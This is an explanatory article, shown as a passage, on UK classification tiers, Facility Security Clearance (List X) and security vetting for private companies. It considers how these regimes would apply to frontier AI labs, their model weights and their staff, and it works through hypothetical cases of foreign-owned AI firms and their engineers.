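# UK facility clearance (List X) and security vetting for private companies, and whether they should apply to frontier AI labs

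## What the UK government classifies and how companies come to hold it

In the United Kingdom, a private company may keep secret government material on its own premises only after the government has cleared the site and vetted the staff who will handle the material. The site clearance is called Facility Security Clearance (FSC), though many people still use its older name, List X. It exists for contractors that guard the government's secrets. A frontier AI lab mainly guards a model it made itself, and people disagree on whether the same regime suits both kinds of company.

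Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's main asset is its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the lab's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them closed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. On that one measure, a thief who stole the newest closed weights would gain a lead of some months over what is free to download.

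AI labs work with the British government largely by choice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to develop safeguards with industry and says the institute does not want to mandate them. The rules on classified information are much stricter, but they bind only those who handle the government's information.

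### The three tiers

The Cabinet Office's current *Government Security Classifications Policy* (GSCP), dated August 2024, sorts government information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. To choose a tier, officials must weigh the damage that would follow if someone stole, lost or wrongly disclosed the information together with how much interest attackers are likely to take in it and how capable those attackers are. *Guidance 1.2*, the Cabinet Office's companion note on SECRET material, defines that tier by serious harm combined with highly capable attackers.

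OFFICIAL covers most of the information the public sector produces. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) puts 80% of its information in this tier, according to Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?* A leak should do no more than moderate damage, although the Cabinet Office accepts that in exceptional cases it could threaten a life. The likely attackers include disgruntled staff, activists, criminals and foreign states. *Guidance 1.5*, written for security advisers, compares the threat to that faced by a large UK private company, and the protection is similar too: commercially available IT products, locked storage, and a pre-employment check called the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). Foreign intelligence services may still target OFFICIAL information, but officials have decided that guaranteed protection against them would cost more than it is worth at this tier.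 An AI lab can therefore do a good deal of government work without a cleared site or vetted staff.

SECRET covers information whose compromise could cause serious harm. It could threaten life, make a military capability unusable, damage relations with a friendly country badly enough to bring a formal protest, weaken critical national infrastructure such as power and water, or seriously harm the country's commercial and economic interests. The Cabinet Office expects attacks from capable states, state-sponsored cybercrime groups and some organised criminals, who may build their tools for a specific target. It therefore requires secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure, and Security Check (SC) vetting for anyone with regular or uncontrolled access. But *Guidance 1.5* warns that SECRET controls give no assured protection against the most capable states if they are determined enough.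 That limit matters for proposals to treat model weights as SECRET, because the people who make them worry most about theft by those states.

TOP SECRET is for information that directly supports or informs the national security of the UK or its allies and needs extremely high assurance against every threat. The Cabinet Office assumes that advanced hostile states will prioritise this information and commit money, people and technical effort to obtaining it over long periods, combining human agents with technical attacks. The harms from a compromise include loss of life, exceptionally grave damage to the armed forces and long-term damage to the economy. Regular or uncontrolled access requires Developed Vetting (DV), a deeper check than SC.

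Officials must use judgement to apply the tests. Marking information too low exposes it to attackers whom the controls cannot stop, while marking it too high keeps it from colleagues who need it. *Guidance 1.2* cautions against marking SECRET material as TOP SECRET for the latter reason. The correct classification can also change. For example, a closely held announcement may be SECRET until the minister makes it and OFFICIAL afterwards.

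### Markings that narrow access within a tier

OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within the OFFICIAL tier, not a fourth tier. Officials add it to information that they do not intend to publish, that would interest attackers, activists or the media, and whose loss would probably do moderate damage to the work or reputation of government. Staff share marked information only with people who need to know it. According to the government's guidance on *'OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE' data and IT*, a computer system fit for OFFICIAL data may also be fit for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data. Under *Guidance 1.1*, a contractor that wants to pass OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information to its own overseas branches must follow whatever approval process its government customer has set.

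National caveats limit access by nationality. The best known is UK EYES ONLY, and wider ones include FIVE EYES ONLY, for the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials can apply them only to SECRET and TOP SECRET material. Nobody may release that material to a foreign national whose country the caveat leaves out, even one who lives and works in Britain, without the consent of the person who created it. Passing vetting does not change this, because the Cabinet Office treats the caveat as a matter "of nationality only". An American engineer with Security Check clearance could work on many SECRET documents in a lab's London office and still have no right to open one marked UK EYES ONLY. The caveats could restrict labs that recruit worldwide more than vetting does.

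### Who decides, and what a contract brings in

The person who creates a piece of information, whom the policy calls the information creator, decides its tier. Only the creator, within the organisation where the information originated, can change the classification later, though other users may challenge it with a reasoned argument.

Company information enters the classification system through government contracts. *PPN 012* (2025), a notice to government buyers, applies the policy to any information that a supplier creates, processes, stores or manages as part of a government contract. *Guidance 1.6*, the note for contractors, covers information "entrusted to them, or produced by them under contract". A company can therefore hold SECRET documents that its own staff wrote, even if the government gave it none.

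The department or other body that places the contract, known as the contracting authority, must tell the company what it will be holding. It does so in a document, often a Security Aspects Letter, that lists each part of the work with a description, a classification and any special handling rules. The letter also covers equipment that would reveal secrets if examined, because hardware is not normally marked with a classification. Departments may require more than the standard controls, but they must warn bidders before the contract and keep the extra requirements proportionate to the risk. A subcontractor takes on the same duties as the company, and its own letter should describe only the parts it will handle. The *Contractual process* (2018), the government's rules for classified contracts, has since 2011 included a procedure for companies to challenge a classification they think is wrong.

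Most of a frontier lab's property falls outside the policy, which applies to information that people create or handle for the government. A model that a lab trains with its own money for its own customers does not qualify, even though the theft of a leading model might well do enough damage to reach SECRET, where serious economic harm is one of the criteria. The boundary is less clear when a lab also does government work. If it trained a special version of its model on SECRET data under a defence contract, that version would presumably count as information produced under the contract. The policy also covers material that outsiders entrust to the government, so AISI would have to protect a confidential document that a lab gave it, but the policy would not cover the lab's own copy.

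### History and legal standing

The present three tiers took effect on 2 April 2014, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual*, which also mentions an update in 2018. They replaced six markings: UNCLASSIFIED, PROTECT, RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Forces News explains that the government reduced the number to make correct classification easier and to put every part of government on a single framework.

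A larger revision took effect on 30 June 2023, and departments and suppliers had twelve months to bring it into their contracts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.7*. It kept the three tiers but rewrote their definitions, standardised the extra markings and added rules for remote working. Smaller changes in August 2024 dealt mostly with personal data and added advice for officials on handling old markings in long-running contracts.

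The Cabinet Office describes the GSCP as an administrative system and "not a statutory scheme", so a company's duty to follow it comes from the contract it signed. The main criminal laws protecting classified information are the Official Secrets Act 1989, most of whose offences require a damaging disclosure, and the National Security Act 2023, which deals with spying for foreign powers. People who compromise classified information may also face disciplinary action or lose their clearance.

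### One report at three tiers

To see what the tiers mean in practice, suppose AISI hires a private company to find out whether a frontier model could help someone attack an electricity network, and the company writes up the results. The contracting authority would be the Cabinet Office, which took over responsibility for AISI under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

If the report describes the test methods and gives overall scores, it belongs at OFFICIAL. AISI publishes such findings, including the comparison of open and closed models. If the report also describes a way to bypass the model's safeguards that the lab has not yet fixed, AISI would probably mark it OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

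If the company then adds working instructions for disabling control equipment that named British network operators use, both tests point to SECRET, because a leak could seriously damage national infrastructure and a capable hostile state would want the document. The report could also reach SECRET by accumulation. *Guidance 1.5* allows for a set of data to need a higher tier than its parts, because connections between harmless items can be more useful to an attacker than the items themselves. For example, a list of weak points and a list of which operators have them might each be OFFICIAL but become SECRET when combined.

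In the last version, AISI supplies intelligence from an agent inside a foreign government showing that the state plans to use the model for such an attack. This version is TOP SECRET because disclosure could get the agent killed and end a very valuable intelligence operation.

The company's duties change at each step. The table draws on *Guidance 1.1*, *Guidance 1.2* and *Guidance 1.3*, which set the handling rules for the three tiers in turn, and on the controls in *Guidance 1.5*.

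| | OFFICIAL | SECRET | TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with regular access | BPSS check | Security Check | Developed Vetting |
| Computers | Ordinary company systems that meet government standards | Approved systems on a secure isolated network | Systems approved specifically for TOP SECRET |
| Meetings | Anywhere, with care about eavesdroppers | Private rooms; phones and smartwatches normally stay outside | Accredited rooms; devices banned without specific approval |
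| Working from home | Allowed | Allowed on approved devices; paper copies only in exceptional cases | Forbidden |
| Carrying a paper copy in the UK | One sealed, opaque envelope | Senior approval, two envelopes and an SC-cleared carrier | Senior approval, a locked container and two DV-cleared escorts |
| Destroying a paper copy | Shredder or confidential waste bin | Approved equipment and an entry in a register | The creator's written approval, a DV-cleared witness and an entry in a register |

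The big step for the company is from OFFICIAL to SECRET. If the report is OFFICIAL, the company can work much as it would for any careful commercial client. If it is SECRET, the company needs a cleared site, vetted staff, a register of documents and a network isolated from the one it uses for everything else. The network would probably give an AI company the most trouble. Under *Guidance 1.5*, SECRET material should generally be stored locally rather than in the cloud, and AI developers do much of their work on rented cloud computers. If the testers had to feed SECRET material to the model itself, they would need a copy of the model running inside the isolated network, so the lab would have to agree to put its weights there.

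In all three versions, the classification applies to the report. The lab's own copy of the weights keeps the status it had before testing began, even in the TOP SECRET version. Whether ministers could classify the weights themselves is a separate legal question.

### Information, sites and people

The government's collected guidance, *Government security* (2013), separates classification from the rules on industrial security and personnel security. Classification determines how much protection information needs. Under the industrial security rules, the government checks the company site that will hold anything at SECRET or above, and grants or refuses FSC. Under the personnel security rules, it vets the people who will have access. UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the Cabinet Office body that does most of this vetting, is due to join a new OneGov Delivery Agency under the 2026 reorganisation.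 A company that wants to keep the SECRET version of the report in its own office needs both approvals, because vetted staff may not store it at an uncleared site, and unvetted staff may not read it even at a cleared one.

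## How a company site is cleared to hold secret material

A company needs Facility Security Clearance when it has to keep material at SECRET or above on its own premises. For material that belongs to a foreign government or a body such as NATO, the threshold is CONFIDENTIAL, a grade that Britain dropped in 2014 but some partners still use. Both thresholds come from the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024). If a company's staff will read SECRET documents only inside a government building, the staff need vetting but the company's site needs no clearance. A frontier lab could therefore send a few vetted engineers to work on government computers without getting its own offices cleared.

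Clearance is granted to each site rather than to the company as a whole, so a contractor that holds secret material at three sites needs three clearances. A company may set aside part of a building for classified work, provided it keeps uncleared visitors out of that part. Clearance for a lab's London office would not cover its data centres or its offices abroad.

Version 1.4 of the policy, dated March 2024, appears to be current. The web page for the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* (ISAC), which clears defence suppliers, lists several changes up to April 2026 but no newer edition. The ministry's running list of notices to suppliers, *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), still included the 2023 notice about the policy in December 2026.

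### From List X to FSC

For years, the names "List X" and "FSC" were both in use. The UK government's *Industrial Security* (2018), a set of rules for all departments, explains that departments recorded contractors holding SECRET assets on "List X", and that a listed site was "also known as" having an FSC. The list saved departments from repeating expensive checks on a company that another department had already cleared. By May 2021, the UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) called List X the previous name. The MOD issued the first version of its FSC policy in January 2023, though suppliers still fill in a "ListXtranet" form to get an account on a restricted website.

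Some of the rules changed along with the name. In 2018 a department could award a contract to a company with only provisional status and send an adviser to review the site afterwards. The MOD now requires full clearance first. The 2018 rules also allowed an overseas parent to transfer only a "manageable number" of foreign nationals to a cleared British subsidiary, and departments had to approve that number. The MOD's 2024 policy does not repeat this limit, but it covers only defence suppliers, so the older rule may still apply to companies that work for other departments.

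### Finding a sponsor and bidding

Companies cannot apply for FSC themselves, so they need a contracting authority to sponsor them. The Ministry of Defence accepts four kinds of sponsor: a UK department or agency, a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain, an international organisation such as NATO, and a supplier that already holds FSC and has its customer's agreement to subcontract classified work. A defence company that holds FSC could therefore sponsor a lab if it wanted to build the lab's model into a secret system and its customer agreed. But a lab could not obtain FSC just to reassure the public or its investors, because it must have a legitimate reason to hold classified assets on its premises.

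The route is less clear for a lab whose government customer is AISI. Each department must clear and inspect its own suppliers, and ISAC does this for MOD contracts. ISAC also serves "selected" other departments, according to the Government Security Centres (2025), a group of shared services that includes ISAC. AISI is not part of the MOD, so its parent department would have to clear the lab's site unless ISAC agreed to act for AISI. The Government Security Group, which sets security policy from the Cabinet Office, proposes in its *Government Security Centres (GSeCs) Three-Year Plan* (2025) to extend ISAC's work across government by 2028. It accepts that this would take more money, staff and technology.

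A company does not need FSC to bid for a classified contract. The MOD's contracting staff are not allowed to favour bidders that already hold it, partly because a losing bidder could sue. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research agency, follows the same rule and starts the clearance process for a winning supplier's site if the supplier lacks FSC.

Before the tender, officials may hold talks with an uncleared company, but they may not send it anything above OFFICIAL. They can show its staff more sensitive material at a government site if the staff have passed the right checks. They should also describe the likely security measures early enough for bidders to estimate the cost.

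If bidders need SECRET material at their own sites to prepare their bids, ISAC makes its checks on the company early and can grant a Provisional FSC. It may also inspect the premises, to a standard that depends on how much risk the contracting authority will accept. However, the MOD prefers bidders to use a site the government has already approved. If bidders do not need the material, an uncleared company may bid, but the tender documents must warn that it will need FSC to win the contract.

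### Checks, site review and inspections

Once the contracting authority has chosen an uncleared company, the company fills in the Government Industry Security Assurance (GISA) form and sends it to ISAC. ISAC then asks other organisations, which the 2024 policy does not name, about the company's competence and reliability. In 2018 the UK government told departments to consult the Security Service (MI5), the export control authorities and HM Revenue and Customs, and to check the company's finances. It also warned companies with foreign owners or directors that officials might contact the security authorities of the countries concerned, which could delay approval.

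ISAC also appoints an adviser, who reviews the site's physical security, the company's management structure and its procedures, and tells the company what to improve. When the improvements are in place, ISAC confirms the clearance in writing and informs the local police. The contracting authority may not award the contract until ISAC has confirmed the clearance. If ISAC refuses clearance, the authority must choose another bidder or run the tender again. The policy sets no deadline for ISAC's decision, so choosing an uncleared lab could hold up a project.

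After the contract is signed and before classified work begins, the adviser returns to brief the company's security managers and carry out a risk assessment with them. The assessment may lead to further work, such as new barriers, alarms or structural changes. ISAC then inspects the site every two years if it holds material up to SECRET, and every year if it holds TOP SECRET.

An AI lab may replace its models and much of its hardware in the two years between visits. The rules partly allow for this, because the company must immediately tell ISAC and the contracting authority about any change that might affect security, including changes to its IT or premises. ISAC also repeats its checks on the company whenever the ownership or executive board changes.

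Clearance is meant to last only as long as it is needed. When a contract ends and the company no longer needs classified assets on its site, the contracting authority must ensure they are removed or securely destroyed, and tell ISAC. ISAC reviews every company on its database at least once every three years. According to the Government Security Centres, more than 700 sites hold FSC, and ISAC has removed 75 organisations or sites that no longer needed its services. A lab that did one secret project would probably lose its clearance some time after the project ended.

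### The board and the security staff

The company must be registered at Companies House, the UK's register of companies. At least half of its board of directors, or of its UK management board, must be British nationals who legally live in the UK. Dual nationals count if one of their nationalities is British, subject to any restrictions. If the board is split exactly in half, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The Ministry of Defence may require a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold particularly large quantities of classified material.

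The company must also fill several security posts. The table gives the duties and the nationality rules in the 2024 policy.

| Post | Duty | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Board Level Contact | Takes responsibility for security on the board | A vetted British or dual national |
| Facility Security Controller | Runs security at the site from day to day | A vetted British or dual national |
| Personnel Security Controller | Decides which employees to put forward for vetting | A vetted British or dual national |
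| Cyber Security Officer | Checks cyber compliance and manages incidents | No nationality rule stated |
| Crypto Custodian, if the site holds encryption material | Receives, stores and disposes of it | No nationality rule stated |
| Atomic Liaison Officer, if the site needs ATOMIC information | Protects that information | No nationality rule stated |

One person may be both Facility Security Controller and Personnel Security Controller, but a large supplier needs a full-time Facility Security Controller with supporting staff. Under the contract, the whole board remains responsible for the government's assets.

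Every company with FSC must also go through Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), which tests how well it manages staff once vetting, covered in the next section, has cleared them for access. The company must keep a register of vetted staff with a reason for each clearance, assess the risk that an insider could do harm, watch for worrying behaviour and report changes in people's circumstances. In return, it can sponsor its own employees for vetting instead of asking its government customer to do so. It sends ISAC a report every year and goes through a fuller review every three years.

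To join IPSA, the UK government requires a company to have at least 20 vetted people, or a forecast that it will reach 20 within three years. A small AI team might struggle to meet this, although ISAC has excused some companies, such as sole traders, for whom it thought IPSA inappropriate. The company must also have a contract with the MOD, an MOD subcontractor, a foreign equivalent of the MOD or an international defence organisation. The Government Security Centres confirm that some companies have dropped out of the process because they worked only for other departments. A lab whose only classified customer was AISI would therefore not qualify, and AISI's parent department would have to sponsor the lab's staff for vetting.

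ISAC had assured 277 companies under IPSA by February 2025. Another page of the same review gives more than 450, which may include companies still in the process. A company can get IPSA without FSC if it supplies vetted people but holds nothing classified at its own site. The Government Security Group welcomes the fact that more companies are doing this, because fewer then hold classified material unnecessarily. IPSA alone would suit a lab whose engineers worked only on government premises.

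### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The MOD does not bar foreign-owned companies from FSC, but it asks whether they are under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that may be contrary to UK national security. The power counts "whether exercised or not", so a British subsidiary could be under FOCI even if its foreign parent has never interfered with it.

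ISAC must review these factors, which concern the company, the foreign interest and that interest's government:

- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK;
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer, or of enforcement action over it;
- the type and sensitivity of the assets that the site will hold;
- the nature and extent of the foreign influence;
- how much of the company a foreign government or other party owns or controls.

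The Ministry of Defence does not say how much weight each factor carries or what level of ownership would lead it to refuse clearance. ISAC can therefore treat a company owned by a close ally differently from one owned by a hostile state, but companies will find the result hard to predict.

The rule on British directors and the security terms in the contract guard against foreign influence at every company with FSC, whether or not ISAC has found any. The board rule is weakened by the fact that a parent that owns all the shares can normally replace the directors, so ISAC relies on reporting to catch this. The company must report any change to the board immediately, and in advance where possible. It must do the same for a proposed change of ownership or control, including any purchase that would take a foreign interest to 5% or more of the company's stock. It must also report when it appoints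 someone who is not British, or who holds dual nationality, to a post with influence over who works on classified projects.

If a company changes owner, its existing contracts do not pass automatically to the new owner, who must first satisfy both ISAC and the contracting authority that the classified assets will stay protected. FSC holders also count as critical suppliers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers screen takeovers.

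### What the contract requires

FSC shows that a site is fit to hold secret material, but the contract creates the legal duties. By default, the MOD does not give suppliers its internal security manual. According to the MOD's *Release of JSP 440 to Industry*, suppliers instead follow the government's general security standard, the terms of their contracts, the public notices, and further notices that only FSC holders can read. Outsiders can therefore see most, but not all, of the rules.

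The Security Aspects Letter tells the company which parts of the work are classified. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) says the company's security obligations begin only when the contracting authority has notified it in writing. The company must sign an acknowledgement before work starts. Officials must review the letter at least once a year and issue a separate one for each contract. The ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre page describes the letter as the legal instrument by which a contractor may face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

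The letter should identify classified components in as much detail as possible. The MOD gives the example of a radio transmitter that is not secret in itself but works on a secret frequency. During manufacture, the company must protect only the parts that would reveal the frequency. Once assembled, the whole transmitter becomes SECRET. By the same reasoning, a model trained on secret records might become SECRET if someone could recover the records from its weights.

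MOD contracts use standard numbered clauses called Defence Conditions, or DEFCONs. DEFCON 659A applies to contracts at SECRET or above and requires the company to meet the government's security standard. DEFCON 660 covers OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material. DEFCON 531 requires both sides to keep each other's information confidential, which gives a lab some protection for technical details it shares with the ministry.

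The MOD also attaches conditions for OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material to every classified contract. They bar a company from using the material for any purpose outside the contract without written consent. A lab would need that consent, for instance, to add the material to the training data for its commercial models. The company may still use documents it produced outside the contract.

**Privately funded technology.** One of the attached conditions covers property that a company has paid for itself. The MOD uses the term "private venture" for defence-related work that it has not funded. UK defence suppliers must have the MOD's Directorate of Security and Resilience formally grade such work if it involves variants of standard military equipment; military or civil equipment that depends on expertise or technology gained from defence contracts; or equipment "of defence importance" that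 does not derive from defence contracts. If the MOD grades the work OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, the supplier needs government approval before promoting or selling it to a foreign customer.

This may be the most important clause in the notice for AI labs. It would seem to cover a military version of a model, built at the lab's own expense, and it might cover a commercial model that relied on techniques the lab had learned on a defence contract. It is less clear whether it covers a general-purpose model. Such a model may well have defence importance, but the notice gives aircraft, vehicles and ships as its examples and does not mention AI. The condition binds only companies that have accepted it as defence suppliers, so a lab could avoid it by declining defence work.

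**Subcontractors.** The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) forbids suppliers from giving SECRET material to a British subcontractor that has only a Provisional FSC. If the subcontractor has a full FSC, the supplier need only inform the MOD project team and ISAC. Otherwise, the supplier must apply for permission on Form 1686, which also starts the clearance process. The form includes the name of anyone who owns more than a fifth of the subcontractor.

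The rules are tighter for sharing material overseas. A supplier needs permission to share even OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material with an overseas company. An overseas site must already hold a clearance to receive SECRET material, and ISAC arranges for that country's security authority to oversee the work. The rules also cover joint ventures and other collaboration without a subcontract. A lab that rented space in someone else's data centre for SECRET work would presumably need that site cleared too.

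**Incidents.** The company must immediately report any loss or compromise of classified defence material to the contracting authority and to the MOD's warning and reporting point for industry. The Facility Security Controller must then ensure that the breach is fully investigated and report its effects to the contracting authority. Dstl also requires immediate reports of any cyber incident that could affect its data or the MOD's, including incidents at subcontractors. Under these rules, a lab would have to report the theft of its commercial model only if the intruder had also reached, or might have reached, government material.

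**Cyber security.** DEFCON 658 applies separately from FSC, and a company may have to meet it even if it holds nothing secret on its site. The buyer completes an online risk assessment for the contract, and the supplier must then meet the matching controls in defence standard DEFSTAN 05-138 and pass the requirement down to its own suppliers. The Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model* gives guidance for each level of risk. A company that falls short can agree a plan to catch up. Rolls-Royce's *Toolkit for MOD cyber requirements* (2025), for example, asks its suppliers either to comply before they receive an order or to give dates by which they will. A 2026 notice covers the use of Defence Cyber Certification, a certificate for suppliers, as evidence that a company meets the DEFCON 658 controls.

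The latest version of the standard puts more weight on the resilience of the supplier's whole organisation. DEFCON 658 may therefore do more than FSC to secure a lab's ordinary systems, since FSC concerns the places where the lab keeps classified assets. Because 2026 is the new version's first year of operation, the Ministry of Defence's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026) tells project teams to consider the new requirements when they set deadlines for fixing faults.

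### Costs, refusals and penalties

ISAC charges nothing for clearance, but the company pays for any changes to its buildings, computers and administration. It can include the cost of security measures in its bid, so the government may pay for them through the contract price. If the company loses the bid, it has no contract through which to recover what it has already spent.

If the checks raise concerns, ISAC must weigh the risk, consult other authorities where necessary and record the reasons for its decision. It may be unable to share those reasons with the company on national security grounds. The FSC policy describes no appeal procedure, and the IPSA policy states that there is no right of appeal. A rejected lab might never learn whether the problem was an investor, a director or something it could have fixed.

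A company that fails to protect classified material may face contractual penalties, lose the contract or lose its FSC. Serious cases can be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act or the National Security Act. Apart from prosecution, these penalties only work if the company has a contract or clearance to lose. They would matter a great deal to a defence manufacturer that depends on MOD orders, but probably much less to a frontier lab that earns most of its money elsewhere.

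The Ministry of Defence points out that companies can use the same controls to protect their own technology and expertise. A lab that had built a secure isolated network for government work might keep its most valuable weights there too, though the policy doesn't require this.

### The secrecy of the clearance

A company may not advertise that it has FSC. Its clearance status is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, because publicity would draw attention to what the site holds and make it a more likely target. The company may tell only government staff and other cleared suppliers. It may not mention the clearance in job advertisements or exhibition material, and it must get approval for any application for a King's Award, a British business honour, if the application touches on security. The UK government also forbids companies from using IPSA in their marketing.

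Companies also need permission to publish material from a classified contract, including scientific papers. This would be a real change for researchers used to publishing their results. The secrecy around FSC also means that the public cannot check whether a particular frontier lab holds it. To use clearance to reassure the public that labs are secure, ministers would have to relax this secrecy or publish some other proof.

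### An example: a foreign-owned AI company

Suppose a Canadian AI company has a wholly owned subsidiary in London. The MOD wants a model to predict faults in warships from SECRET maintenance records, and the subsidiary would hold the records at its office.

An MOD project team sponsors the work. Bidders do not need the records to prepare their bids, so the subsidiary can compete without a Provisional FSC. It includes the cost of a secure room and an isolated network in its price, and the project team selects it. The company then sends ISAC the GISA form, and the project team waits for clearance before awarding the contract.

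The board is the first obstacle. Two of its five directors are British nationals who live in London, and the other three are Canadian. That makes the board 40% British, which is below the minimum. Appointing one more British director who lives in the UK would make it three out of six, which is enough if the chair is also British and has a casting vote. If the MOD decides that the quantity of records calls for a British majority, the company needs two such directors, making four out of seven. A British director who lived in Toronto would not count, because the rule requires UK residence as well as nationality.

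ISAC then considers FOCI. The Canadian parent can clearly direct the subsidiary, so the assessment depends on whether it might do so against British interests. Canada is a close ally, which should help, but ISAC would still look at the parent's record on technology transfer and at who owns the parent, since an investor from a less friendly country might have a large stake.

The company appoints a vetted British director as Board Level Contact and a vetted British employee to run site and personnel security. It forecasts 12 vetted staff in the first year and 25 by the third, which meets the IPSA threshold. The adviser reviews the office and asks for stronger doors and better control of visitors. When the work is finished, ISAC grants FSC and the MOD awards the contract.

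The Security Aspects Letter lists the maintenance records as SECRET. It should also state how the model is classified. The company copies its ordinary weights onto the isolated network and trains them further on the records. The original weights stay on the company's commercial servers and are not classified. The adapted weights are produced under the contract, and the MOD would probably mark them SECRET because they could reveal which ships have which faults.

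The subsidiary must now restrict its parent's access to the adapted weights. Engineers in Toronto can examine them at their own office only if the subsidiary gets permission on Form 1686 and the Canadian authorities clear the site. If the engineers come to London instead, they must prove their security clearance through official channels, and the MOD normally asks for 20 working days' notice of such a visit. The MOD rarely allows people to work on SECRET material at home, and only with the ISAC adviser's written consent.

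A year later the parent raises money and sells 8% of its shares to a foreign fund. The 5% reporting rule refers to stock in the cleared company, so it may not cover a sale of shares in the parent. The subsidiary would be wise to report the sale anyway, because it must tell ISAC about any change that may affect its security status. AI companies raise money often, so a lab with FSC could end up making several such reports between inspections.

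When the contract ends, the MOD must make sure that the subsidiary returns or destroys the records and the adapted weights. The company keeps the original model and may continue to sell it. ISAC will not have inspected the commercial servers that hold the original model unless they were at the cleared site.

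## How private-sector staff are vetted

Employees of private companies cannot apply for security clearance themselves. The government department responsible for a role decides whether it needs clearance and at what level, and a sponsor then applies. The sponsor is usually a human resources officer or a company's security controller, according to UKSV's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. A contractor's staff need their government customer to sponsor them, unless the company has joined Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA) and can sponsor them itself. The sponsor must confirm that the role needs clearance and that the person has passed the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check.

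The clearance belongs to the sponsor rather than the employee. When an engineer leaves, the sponsor must tell UKSV, and a new employer that needs her to have clearance must request a transfer. A lab therefore cannot have all its researchers vetted as a precaution, and a researcher cannot get clearance in the hope of finding classified work later.

### The levels

The table follows *National security vetting*, the government's guide to clearance levels, updated in September 2024. Each review period is a maximum, and the organisation that carries the risk can review a clearance sooner.

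| Level | What it gives access to | Main checks | Review | Review for staff of contractors without FSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS (not a clearance) | OFFICIAL; SECRET only in exceptional cases, under supervision and with written permission | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None stated | None stated |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | Public figures at risk from terrorists, information useful to terrorists, and certain sites without an escort | BPSS, a security questionnaire, employer's records, all convictions including spent ones, MI5 records | 10 years | 5 years |
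| Security Check (SC) | Regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | The CTC checks plus credit and financial history | 10 years | 7 years |
| Enhanced SC | As SC, for agreed roles that need more assurance, such as those with SECRET codeword material | The SC checks plus financial and internet questionnaires, a review of finances and a detailed interview | None stated | None stated |
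| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET; any TOP SECRET codeword material | The SC checks plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | 7 years | 7 years, if the contractor manages its staff's security effectively |
| Enhanced DV | A very small number of posts agreed in advance with UKSV and the Cabinet Office | DV-type checks plus questions on family and travel and an interview with the supervisor | None stated | None stated |

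Codeword material is especially sensitive information that only named people may see. A spent conviction is one old enough that people do not normally have to disclose it to an employer.

CTC and Level 1B have the same criteria and checks. UKSV introduced Level 1B in October 2022 as part of a programme to modernise vetting. The Cabinet Office closed the programme two years later after concerns about its cost and scope (Dunton, *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme*, 2024). The Accreditation Check is for airport and airline workers and has no bearing on AI labs.

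CTC and Level 1B are mainly about terrorism, so a lab doing classified work would mostly need SC and DV. UKSV normally decides an SC case from records and a questionnaire, and interviews the applicant only if it has concerns. Every DV applicant has a long interview, and an officer also questions people who know them.

The shorter review periods would affect a lab that sent its engineers to work on government premises instead of getting its own office cleared. The guidance doesn't explain these periods, but it allows shorter clearances for groups such as subcontractors to make up for weaker day-to-day supervision. Companies without FSC have no regular site inspections, so their shorter review periods probably serve the same purpose.

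### Staff who never handle secret papers

SC and DV apply to people whose posts involve handling classified material, and to people in other posts who could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". SC also covers anyone who would learn enough to form a full picture of a SECRET plan or project. DV also covers people with frequent, uncontrolled access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material. An older edition of the government's vetting policy, *HMG Personnel Security*, includes people who work in critical national infrastructure among those with access to sensitive assets, and lists sabotage as one of the threats.

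The wording matters for AI labs because it concerns the harm a person could do. Suppose the MOD uses a lab's commercial model to help plan military supplies. An engineer at the lab who has never seen a classified document might be able to tamper with the model's training so that it fails in a crisis. If the failure could do as much damage as a leak of SECRET plans, the MOD could reasonably decide that the engineer's role needs SC. The wording might also cover someone who can copy a leading model's weights, if the theft would seriously harm the country. On a broad reading, it would cover the lab's system administrators and some data-centre staff as well as its researchers.

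The government can use the clause to vet someone only if a department is responsible for the role and asks for the clearance, and the employee agrees. The government has not explained how to compare the damage an engineer could do with the damage from a leaked document, and its guidance gives no examples from technology companies. The clause would be most useful to ministers who already had an agreement with a lab and wanted to vet staff beyond the few who read secret papers.

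### A Developed Vetting case

Suppose a lab agrees to run its model on a TOP SECRET network, where one of its engineers will maintain it. The department decides that the role needs DV. After the lab completes the engineer's BPSS check, her sponsor opens an application, and UKSV sends her a link to its online portal.

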